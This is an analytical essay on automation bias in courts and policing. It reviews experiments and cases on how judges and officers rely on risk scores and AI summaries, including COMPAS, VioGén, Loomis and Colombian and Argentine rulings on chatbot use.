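In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked online workers to predict whether 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. After each prediction, participants saw the advice of a program they knew was right 68% of the time, and they could change their answer. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they did so in only 7% of cases. Participants followed the advice more only when the researchers paid them to follow it, not when the researchers paid them for accuracy or told them the true outcome after every case.

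People in such experiments often improve with advice but still do worse than the algorithm alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) found a similar pattern across many kinds of tasks: on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but not better than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examines whether the design of the experiments partly explains this pattern, because people assess advice better when they can learn from outcomes. The Broward County experiment suggests that feedback may not be enough, at least over 50 cases.

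These results may not transfer to judges. The volunteers had no legal training and no caseload, read only a few lines about each defendant, and could not harm anyone with a wrong answer. They also had to make their own prediction before seeing the program's, whereas a judge may read the score first and interpret everything else with it in mind. Experience could make judges more confident than the volunteers in rejecting advice, while time pressure or fear of blame could make them more willing to accept it.

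Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose to study lay people because judges differ in their experience of such tools and in their attitudes to bail, which can make it hard to tell whether the advice caused a difference. Their method isolates the effect of advice, but on people who do not make bail decisions.

### VioGén and partner violence in Spain

Police seem to defer more to Spain's VioGén system, which estimates the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer enters the answers to 35 questions, and the software rates the risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. A woman with a high rating may receive regular patrols, while one with a low rating mainly receives follow-up calls. Officers can overrule the rating but accept it about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).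 Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure.

This figure describes police officers, not judges. Judges can use the rating when deciding on restraining orders, but how often they follow it is unclear. The 95% agreement also does not prove that officers defer to the software. Officers enter the answers behind the rating, so their own judgment and the rating are based on much of the same information, and no trial has measured how often they would agree with the rating without seeing it. However, their working conditions make deference likely. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, which leaves little time to question a rating.

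In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye, and the judge refused a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. The judge relied on the rating, but this was automation bias only if the judge did not properly consider her injuries and account.

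The rating can also influence people after a judge has ruled. Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in 2022, obtained a restraining order, but her husband largely ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told the police would do nothing because of the low score. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the attack she had reported.

The New York Times found that 55 of 98 women who were later killed had been rated negligible or low risk. This does not show that the ratings are worthless, because about 83% of women in active cases are rated that low. If that share was the same when these women died, women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be killed, even though they received more protection. The government also credits the system with helping to reduce repeat attacks, so more overrides would not necessarily save lives.

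The danger is greatest when the answers are incomplete. Some women withhold information out of fear or shame, and Hemid was tired and wanted to go home during her interview. Police did not interview her neighbours, who had heard her screams. An officer or judge who treats "low risk" as the result of a full investigation may not look for the missing information. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025.

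### Too much deference or too little use

Among American judges who receive risk scores, underuse seems to be a more common problem than overuse. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing tool, which they called "useless" and "boring". *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The second group released over three times as many defendants, yet the defendants assigned to them did not reoffend at a higher rate. If the two groups had comparable cases, the judges who followed the recommendations less were jailing many people without reducing reoffending.

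A judge is wrong to ignore a tool only if the tool would have helped. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have made better decisions by following their tool, but the judge in Dane County lost little by disregarding the PSA.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should ease fears of automation bias. This is a fair reading of the averages, but a judge can rely too much on a tool in some cases and too little in others. Suppose a judge rejects 30 good recommendations and accepts 5 that the case file shows to be mistaken. The high override rate would hide the automation bias. To detect it, researchers would have to look at cases where the score is wrong and the judge has the information to see this. The Virginia and Dane County studies did not examine such cases separately.

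The influence of generative assistants on judges is even harder to see. A court can compare a risk score's recommendation with the judge's decision, but a summary of the file may contain no recommendation. Suppose an assistant writes a memo on a motion to exclude a gun, reporting that the driver agreed to the search but omitting that he changed his mind a minute later. The judge could write the whole ruling in their own words, believe it was independent, and still have relied on the memo for the decisive fact.

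The errors are also harder to count, since no later event shows whether a ruling was legally correct. A court could test for automation bias using closed cases. It could give some judges a complete summary and others a summary that omits an important fact, with the full file available to everyone. If the judges with the incomplete summary ruled differently and few had opened the file, that would be direct evidence of the bias.

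Until courts run such tests, the finding that judges often ignore risk scores is weak evidence that they will ignore AI summaries, because a judge who ignores a summary has to read the file, while ignoring a score takes no effort. The overworked Spanish officers may be a closer comparison, since they do not have time to check a rating properly.

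## Whether warnings and explanations improve reliance

A court that worries about how its judges use a tool can try several simple remedies before replacing it. The court can attach a written warning, state how accurate the tool is, explain each output, ask judges to form a view before they see the output, or show the output only when it is likely to help.

A warning or explanation improves decisions only if it helps judges choose which recommendations to follow. If the tool is usually right, a warning that led judges to reject more of its advice at random would make their decisions worse.

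### Written warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing only if the scores came with written warnings about the tool's limits. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether such warnings work. According to Max Planck Law's summary, 878 American lay people with jury experience considered fifty past cases. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years.

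The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend. They did not change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Bail decisions may have stayed the same because the estimates did not cross the threshold at which participants would detain a defendant. For example, a participant who detains anyone with at least a 40% chance of reoffending would detain a defendant whether the estimate was 60% or 50%.

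Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings more effective by using plain language and adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. In another version, participants saw the prediction before making any decision of their own, and in a third, the sample contained more violent crimes. None of these changes made a real difference. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them the outcomes had a small effect, which became clearer when the researchers also added strong graphical warnings. With those warnings, participants followed the advice less often, but they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth.

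An earlier online experiment tested a one-sentence warning, modelled on the Wisconsin court's wording, that COMPAS might disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. Three equal groups, totalling 225 people, predicted whether real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, with each person judging 40 defendants. People who saw no score were right 54.2% of the time, those who saw the COMPAS score 51.0%, and those who saw the score with the warning 53.5%. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time. No participant mentioned the warning when asked how they had used the scores.

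The scores did influence people, however. In a follow-up, the researchers lowered every score by up to three points on a ten-point scale for one group and raised it by up to three for another. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.9 on average, and the second rated the same defendants at 6.0. This is an anchoring effect, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little.

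Warnings may work better when a tool's errors follow a pattern that people can learn. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified tissue samples with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of sample, then continued without it. Warnings about AI error made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. A warning that a tool overestimates risk for women might help a judge because it identifies the cases that need care. The Wisconsin warnings are mostly too general to identify such cases.

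A warning about accuracy also does not change a judge's incentives. Albright suggests that some judges follow a score to protect themselves from blame, and they can believe the warning and still do so.

### Accuracy figures

Officials often use a tool without knowing how frequently it is right. RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, does not show its users what share of its high-risk ratings come true. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report that 18% do, and that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. A rate as low as 18% is common when few people reoffend and doesn't make RisCanvi useless, but officials need to know it.

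Telling people how accurate an AI is can change what they do. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people forecasting the outcomes of business processes acted differently depending on whether the researchers presented the AI as highly accurate. But Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants made no better decisions after learning that the machine was often wrong. A single accuracy figure is the same for every case, so a judge can use it to decide how much to rely on a tool overall, but not in which cases to rely on it.

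A separate confidence figure for each prediction can help more. In a hypothetical example, a tool is right in 45 of 50 high-confidence cases and 25 of 50 low-confidence cases. A judge who is right 64% of the time in both groups would get 64 of the 100 cases right alone, 70 by always following the tool, and 77 (45 + 32) by following it only when its confidence is high.

Some evidence suggests that telling people how confident a model is can help them decide when to rely on it. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimating house values in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites another in which information about uncertainty improved decisions. Neither experiment concerned courts, and poorly calibrated confidence scores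 would mislead judges in the cases where the scores seem most useful.

### Explanations of an output

Many people expect explanations to help more than warnings because an explanation addresses the specific case. Marusich and colleagues tested explanations with 320 online participants, who predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

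Explanations did not make people more accurate. Neutral explanations made them follow the AI more often, and further analysis suggested that this happened whether its predictions were right or wrong. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation did better than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive explanation, but this difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o, which wrote the explanations, is an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect different results.

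An invented example shows how this can happen. An AI is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Total followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 56 | 15 | 71 | 71 |
| Prediction with explanation | 60 | 19 | 79 | 71 |

The explanation leads the user to accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones. The user relies on the AI more, and may trust it more, but is no more accurate.

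A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier research in which people tended to believe plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. Even when explanations improve reliance, they may not help people tell good advice from bad, because people can improve simply by following advice more often if most of it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the experiment found no evidence that their effect differed between right and wrong advice.

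Explanations are more useful when they make errors easy to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking advice as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Explanations also need to give people information they lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations helped people spot fake reviews, which they found difficult. Explanations barely helped them judge whether a review was positive, because they added little that readers didn't already have.

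These conditions favour explanations that point a judge to the record. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) proposes an assistant for civil cases that quotes the relevant passages and tables from the filings beside each recommendation. A judge can check a quotation in seconds, but still has to read the surrounding record to find anything the assistant left out.

The few experiments with legally trained people mostly measured speed. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues asked 206 law students to find information in legal complaints and assess their quality. AI highlighting of the text cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. One-sentence AI summaries made no difference, and adding them to the highlighting made it less helpful. Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees checked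 AI summaries. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document and increased their trust in the summaries. Faster checking would help a busy court, but greater trust is an improvement only if the summaries are reliable.

An explanation that exposes an improper factor is also worth having, even if the prediction is accurate. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acting as lenders saw an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it had penalised borrowers for being female or non-white. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted the predictions and avoided the explanations. A judge under pressure to clear cases may also prefer not to see the explanation.

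### Deciding before seeing the advice

A judge who writes down a provisional decision before seeing the tool's output at least has an opinion that the tool did not influence. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 Spanish lay people, who read witness statements and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also rated each defendant. Its rating was right in two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

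In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. But once the first group saw the wrong rating and could revise their answers, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group at the same step. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 gave the right answer and 32 chose "medium". A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. A conflicting rating may therefore weaken a judge's correct view without replacing it with the AI's, which could matter where the law demands a high degree of certainty.

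"Cognitive forcing" methods make people think before accepting advice. In an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) found that three such methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Later research has been less encouraging. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* notes that the methods also made people reject correct predictions, and *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about violence risk. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the most effective methods frustrating. Busy judges might therefore stop using them.

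Deciding first also has a drawback when the first view is poor, because people defend it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including predictions of rearrest and diagnoses by dermatologists. When an AI disagreed with a person's first view, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

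In 100 typical cases, the person and the AI disagreed in about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those. People accepted about 7 of the 21 correct answers and rejected about 10 of the 13 wrong ones, so they were right in 17 or 18 of the 34 cases. They would have been right in 21 if they had always adopted the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues propose that when a person and the AI disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer should decide. In their data, the second person chose the AI's answer in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and a different answer in 47% of those where it was wrong. That gives about 21 right decisions in the 34 disagreements. The method was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it usually did better even when the advice came with an explanation. It did not do better in some comparisons involving fake reviews,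 where people working alone did little better than guessing.

A court could try this with a second judge, but it would need one in a large share of cases, between 22% and 49% in these data. The second person also caught fewer of the AI's errors than people who had kept their first view. If two judges are likely to make the same mistake as the tool, for instance because all three use the same police record, the second judge adds little protection.

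In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave roughly equal weight to their own first assessment and the AI's, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. Making a provisional decision before seeing the AI's output may therefore protect a judge least from its influence in a crowded bail court, where time is short.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Another approach is to withhold advice from people who are likely to do better without it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online participants, who each assessed 50 defendants and estimated each one's chance of breaking the terms of pretrial release. Participants first made their own estimate. A second model, trained on earlier participants' predictions, then predicted whether the algorithm's estimate was likely to be closer to the truth. Participants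 saw the algorithm's estimate only if so, which happened in 37% of cases.

Participants who received advice only in selected cases were off by an average of 38 percentage points, about the same as the algorithm. Those who saw the advice every time were off by 42 points, and those who never saw it by 44. When the advice differed from their own estimate, the first group adopted it unchanged 74% of the time, compared with 31% for those who always saw it.

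People seem to find advice more persuasive simply because they see it less often. Those who received advice in randomly chosen cases adopted it 68% of the time, but made worse predictions than people who always saw it. A system that gave advice in the wrong cases could therefore do more harm than one that always gave it.

Selected advice also changed the kind of errors people made. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30% as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms. These numbers come from applying the study's error rates to 1,000 defendants, of whom 326 would break the terms.

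| | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 355 | 118 | 473 |
| Advice every time | 256 | 136 | 392 |
| Selected advice | 154 | 168 | 322 |

Selected advice falsely flagged 102 fewer people than constant advice but missed 31 more who would break the terms. It is better only for someone who considers a wrongful release less than about 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful detention. Someone who considers it worse than that would probably also flag people below 30%, which would change these numbers.

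Constant advice also discouraged some of the participants' better predictions. Without advice, they gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of predictions, and these were more accurate than average. The algorithm never gave a zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost never did either, even in their first estimates. A judge who reads a score in every case might gradually lose a similar ability to judge some cases well without it.

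The experiment did not involve judges. Its second model was a random forest, so if a court copied the design, an opaque tool would determine which information the judge receives. A defendant might reasonably object if the judge was not shown a low score that supported release.

### What each remedy could do for a judge

None of these experiments on warnings, deciding first or selective advice tested judges. The largest recent trial that did, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of AI access and training. Conclusions here about judges are therefore partly inferred from other people's behaviour.

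The robbery defendant's PSA score is 5 instead of 3 because a database wrongly lists an old charge as pending. A general warning that scores can be wrong would probably lower the judge's confidence without changing the decision. An accuracy figure could stop the judge from reading too much into a 5, but it would not reveal the database error.

The published table of points could help the judge or the defence lawyer notice the mistake by directing them to the pending charge. A fluent paragraph about the defendant's "ongoing involvement with the justice system" would be based on the same mistake and make it harder to notice.

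If the judge had read the file and written down a provisional decision to release him, the high score would be a surprise. That would help if it prompted the judge to check the inputs. A judge who simply stuck to the first view would be right about this defendant, but would also ignore the score when it was correct. A system that selected when to show the score would rely on the same faulty record, so it could not identify this as a case in which to withhold the score.

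## What a reasoned decision requires

Even when judges are right to follow a tool, they usually have to give reasons for taking away someone's liberty, which is difficult if they don't know why the tool produced its output. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) notes that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a reasoned judgment as part of a fair trial. In Wisconsin, an appeal court can overturn a sentence if the judge did not give reasons for it.

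### What reasons are for

The duty to give reasons makes judges check their conclusions. A judge who has to write down why a defendant is dangerous may discover that the facts do not support this conclusion, and change it. The defendant also learns from the reasons why he lost. If the judge detained him for missing a hearing, he can show that he was in hospital that day. Reasons also make an appeal useful, because a higher court can correct a mistake only if it can find it.

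Whether an accurate tool could make reasons unnecessary depends on why reasons matter. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe theories that value a party's chance to contest a decision because it helps correct errors. On these theories, reasons matter less as a tool makes fewer errors. They also describe theories that value this chance because it treats the person with respect, in which case the court owes the defendant an explanation even if the tool is never wrong.

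### Reasons for an outcome and reasons for trust

A reason for an outcome is different from a reason for trusting a source. If a defendant has twice fled before trial, that fact about him counts towards detaining him. A test's error rate of one in a thousand is a reason to trust the test, but it isn't specific to this defendant and would be the same if the test had cleared him.

A judge who relies on a source needs both a reason for the outcome and a reason to believe the source. If a laboratory finds a defendant's DNA on a gun, the reason for the outcome is that he probably handled the gun, and the reason to believe the laboratory is its low error rate.

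Metikoš and van Domselaar draw a similar distinction between general explanations, which describe how a system works and how well it performed in tests, and specific explanations of how it reached one output. ADELE, a pilot system that can predict case outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, gives only a general explanation. INACIA, a Brazilian system built on a language model, sorts cases by their legal merits. It gives specific reasons for each result, but these may not describe how the model reached that result.

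A risk score such as "8 out of 10" is a prediction about the defendant, but it is easily mistaken for a fact about him and a reason for the outcome. How much weight it deserves depends on how good the tool is. A judge using the PSA can see which facts produced the score, such as a missed court date, while one using COMPAS can see many of the facts but not how much each one counted.

### The sealed device

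Suppose a court has a device that nobody can open. It shows a red or green light for each defendant, without reasons. Researchers have followed many defendants whom courts released despite a red light, and 99 out of every 100 committed serious violence. A man charged with a minor assault comes before the judge. Nothing in his file suggests that he is dangerous, but the light is red. May the judge detain him based on the light alone?

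This device is much better than one that classifies 99% of people correctly. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 defendants would commit serious violence, and that a device is right about 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It would show a red light for 99 people who would commit serious violence and 99 who would not, so half of its red lights would be wrong.

The argument against detaining the man has four premises:

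1. A judge may detain someone only for reasons that the judge can state.
2. These must include facts about the person or the case that the law allows to count towards detention.
3. The device's record is a reason to trust the device, not a fact of this kind.
4. The device does not reveal the facts behind the red light, so the judge can neither state them nor check that the law allows them.

The judge therefore may not detain the man on the device's prediction alone. The fourth premise matters in practice because a prediction can be accurate and still depend on the man's race or religion. The man also has no specific claim to rebut. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that rested partly on information the defendant had "no opportunity to deny or explain".

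The obvious reply is that courts already trust experts and tests they cannot follow. Few judges understand the chemistry of a blood test or can see what a radiologist sees in a scan. If judges could use only sources they understood, they would lose much of their best evidence. Refusing to use the device would also lead to people being harmed, because if a judge releases 100 people for whom it shows a red light, 99 of them will commit serious violence.

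A blood test, however, gives the judge a reason for the outcome. It shows that a driver had too much alcohol in his blood, which is the fact that matters under the law. The driver can argue that the laboratory mixed up the samples, or ask for a second test. If a psychiatrist calls a man dangerous, the man's lawyer can ask which facts led to this opinion. The device does not provide such facts, and the lawyer has nobody to question about its result.

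This answer works well at sentencing, where the court punishes a crime already committed, because even a perfect prediction of future violence does not show what punishment the man deserves for his assault. The answer works less well at a bail hearing if the only legal question is how likely the defendant is to commit violence. The red light is then excellent evidence, and the third premise looks doubtful, because belonging to a group in which 99% of people turn violent is a fact about the man, even if an unusual one.

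Two objections remain at the bail hearing. The device may depend on a forbidden factor such as race, although researchers could test for this by changing the man's recorded race and checking whether the light changes. Also, the one person in 100 whom the device wrongly flags has no way to show that it is wrong about him. A judge could reasonably hold the man for a day or two while the court looks for other evidence, but detaining him for months on the light alone is much harder to justify.

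Real risk scores are much less accurate than this. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, only a third of those flagged went on to reoffend. A judge who relies on such a tool has much less reason to trust it, so the judge needs stronger reasons for the outcome.

### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on a secret tool at sentencing. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped three charges that were more serious, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them.

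The report prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

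Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways:

- **Accuracy.** He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but could not check a secret calculation. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report, and could argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.
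- **Individual treatment.** He had a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS relies on data about groups. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but thought that a score considered alongside other factors gave the judge more complete information.
- **Gender.** COMPAS takes gender into account. The court held that this made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender.

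The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

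- the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
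- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Warnings like these had little effect on lay people's decisions in the experiments described earlier. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, in effect explaining why they trusted it. She also admitted that the justices did not understand COMPAS. They had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from the company that made it.

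### Why the Loomis rule is hard to police

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. She took relying to mean depending on the score, and considering to mean weighing it with other factors. But a factor that a judge weighs can change the result. If "determinative" means that the score was the only reason, the rule forbids very little, because judges can nearly always name another. If it means that the score changed the result, judges may use the score only when it makes no difference.

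The law professor Christopher Slobogin made a similar criticism in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. All else being equal, he said, a high score will make a person much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison, whatever the court says.

Requiring independent reasons does not solve the problem, because the same facts can support a range of sentences. Suppose a man's crime and record would justify anything from two to six years. Without a score, the judge would choose three. After seeing a high score, the judge chooses five and truthfully lists the facts that support that sentence. The score has added two years, but the written reasons comply with the rule.

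The court's own list of permitted uses adds to the difficulty, because it allows judges to use low scores to identify people who can be spared prison. A judge who spares one man because of his low score and imprisons a similar man with a high score has used the scores to decide who goes to prison.

In Loomis's case, the court relied partly on the sentencing judge's response to Loomis's later challenge. The judge said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, which had only corroborated his other findings. He may have been right. Loomis had 12 earlier arrests and a poor record under supervision, and his own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But the judge was defending his own decision, and people are often unaware of how much a number has influenced them, so a rule that accepts such assurances is hard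 to enforce.

### Judgment T-323 and a chatbot consulted last

The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) concerned a judge who had quoted ChatGPT in a ruling. A mother living in extreme poverty had sued a health insurer on behalf of her autistic son, seeking to have it waive fees for his care and pay for transport to his therapy. In January 2023, an appeal judge upheld a ruling in the boy's favour and included in his decision questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5, along with its answers.

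Colombia's Constitutional Court examined whether a judge or an AI had decided a case about a boy. It found no violation of due process, because the judge had used ChatGPT only after reasoning through the case and deciding it. In his ruling, he first stated his position, then set out the constitutional rules and a precedent with similar facts, and applied them to the boy's case before announcing that he would consult ChatGPT.

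The court still found that the judge had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. It told judges to follow twelve principles, including verifying AI output and not substituting AI for human reasoning. It also ordered the body that runs the judiciary to publish guidance within four months.

The Colombian and Wisconsin courts each upheld a decision because they believed the judge had sufficient reasons without the tool. The Colombian court relied on the order of the text, which is weak evidence of the order in which the judge thought, since he could have consulted ChatGPT first and quoted it last. Readers of his ruling could at least see the questions and answers and check whether the legal reasoning was sound without them, but nobody could do the same with the calculation behind Loomis's score.

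### A robbery conviction with a chatbot's message in it

A judge in the Argentine province of Chubut was less open about using AI. In June 2025, he sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The main evidence was security footage and an expert's comparison of the man and his car with the people and vehicles in the footage. The defence argued that both were invalid, partly because it had seen no proper record of how police obtained the footage. The judge rejected these arguments in part IV of his ruling, just below a chatbot's message he had left in, saying that part IV was re-edited and "ready to copy and paste".

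In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a conviction and ordered a new trial after noticing a leftover line that revealed the trial judge's use of AI. The defence had not complained about AI. The appeal judges could not tell which assistant he had used or what he had asked it to do, so they could not follow his reasoning. They also noted that he seemed to have weighed the evidence before deciding whether it was valid. Judge Carina Estefanía saw a probability that he had delegated the decision, and wrote that the court would never have discovered his use of AI without the leftover line.

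In March 2026, the province's highest court reversed the annulment. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* holds that appeal courts review the reasons a judge states, not the way the judge produced them. Deliberation is secret, and judges do not have to list the materials they used. Chubut's rules on AI require effective human control, but breaking them can invalidate a judgment only if someone shows a serious violation of a constitutional guarantee or actual harm to a party. The court sent the case back to a new panel to decide the defence's original complaints about the evidence.

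The highest court was right that a new trial is a drastic remedy for a careless copy and paste. Judges have never had to disclose every textbook or memo they consulted, and the defendant can still appeal against any bad reason in the text. But the court assumed that sound written reasons show that the judge did the reasoning. That was safer to assume when writing them took thought. Now a language model can produce a competent defence of either result in seconds. Appeal courts can still check whether the reasons are good, but they can no longer tell from the text whether the judge had to think the case through to write them.

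### How reasons can hide deference

Judges often reach a tentative conclusion before they write their reasons, and this can be harmless if they are willing to change it. The danger is that a judge takes the conclusion from a tool and then searches the file only for facts that support it. Each fact in the written reasons may be true even though the decision came from the tool.

The case of the man accused of the shop robbery shows how easily this can happen. A judge who has seen his mistaken PSA score of 5 might write that he is charged with shooting a man, has a criminal record and has failed to appear in court. A judge who has seen the correct score of 3 might write that he has one conviction, for a misdemeanour, has missed only one hearing and has just completed drug treatment. Both rulings would be consistent with the same file, and neither would mention the score.

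Judges' written reasons may leave out what influenced them. In the experiment with 31 federal judges described earlier, the defendant's character seemed to affect their rulings, but none mentioned sympathy. A chatbot can also supply arguments for opposing conclusions. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a Washington, D.C., appeals court split two to one over whether the evidence supported a conviction for leaving a dog in a hot car. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DC Court of Appeals Weighs in on Use of Large Language Models*, both the majority and the dissent used ChatGPT to support their arguments.

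An appeal court cannot read a judge's mind, but it can look for signs of deference. None of them is conclusive.

| Sign | Why it suggests deference | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The ruling repeats an error from the tool's output | The judge probably did not check the file | A party made the same error |
| It ignores the strongest fact against the tool's output | The judge may have looked only for support | The judge thought the fact unimportant |
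| Its reasons would fit almost any defendant | The judge may have added them to a fixed result | A busy court uses standard wording |
| It cites cases that do not exist | Nobody checked the draft | The citations came from a party's lawyer |
| A full draft existed before the evidence ended | The result may have come before the reasons | The draft was provisional |
| The judge explains the tool's role only after a challenge | The explanation may be a defence of the result | Nobody had asked before |

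A repeated error is especially good evidence that a judge relied on the score report without checking it, because the judge is unlikely to have made the same odd mistake independently. If the judge in the robbery case repeats the report's claim that a charge is pending when the court file shows it is closed, the judge probably didn't check the report.

Invented cases are easier to find. *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw* (Willison, 2025) links to an account of a trial judge who based an order on fake cases before an appeal court intervened. The Washington Times (2025) reported that two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, had withdrawn rulings containing AI errors. One blamed an intern and the other a clerk, but both judges had signed the rulings. As AI tools invent fewer cases, this sign of deference to AI will become rarer, even if judges defer just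 as much.

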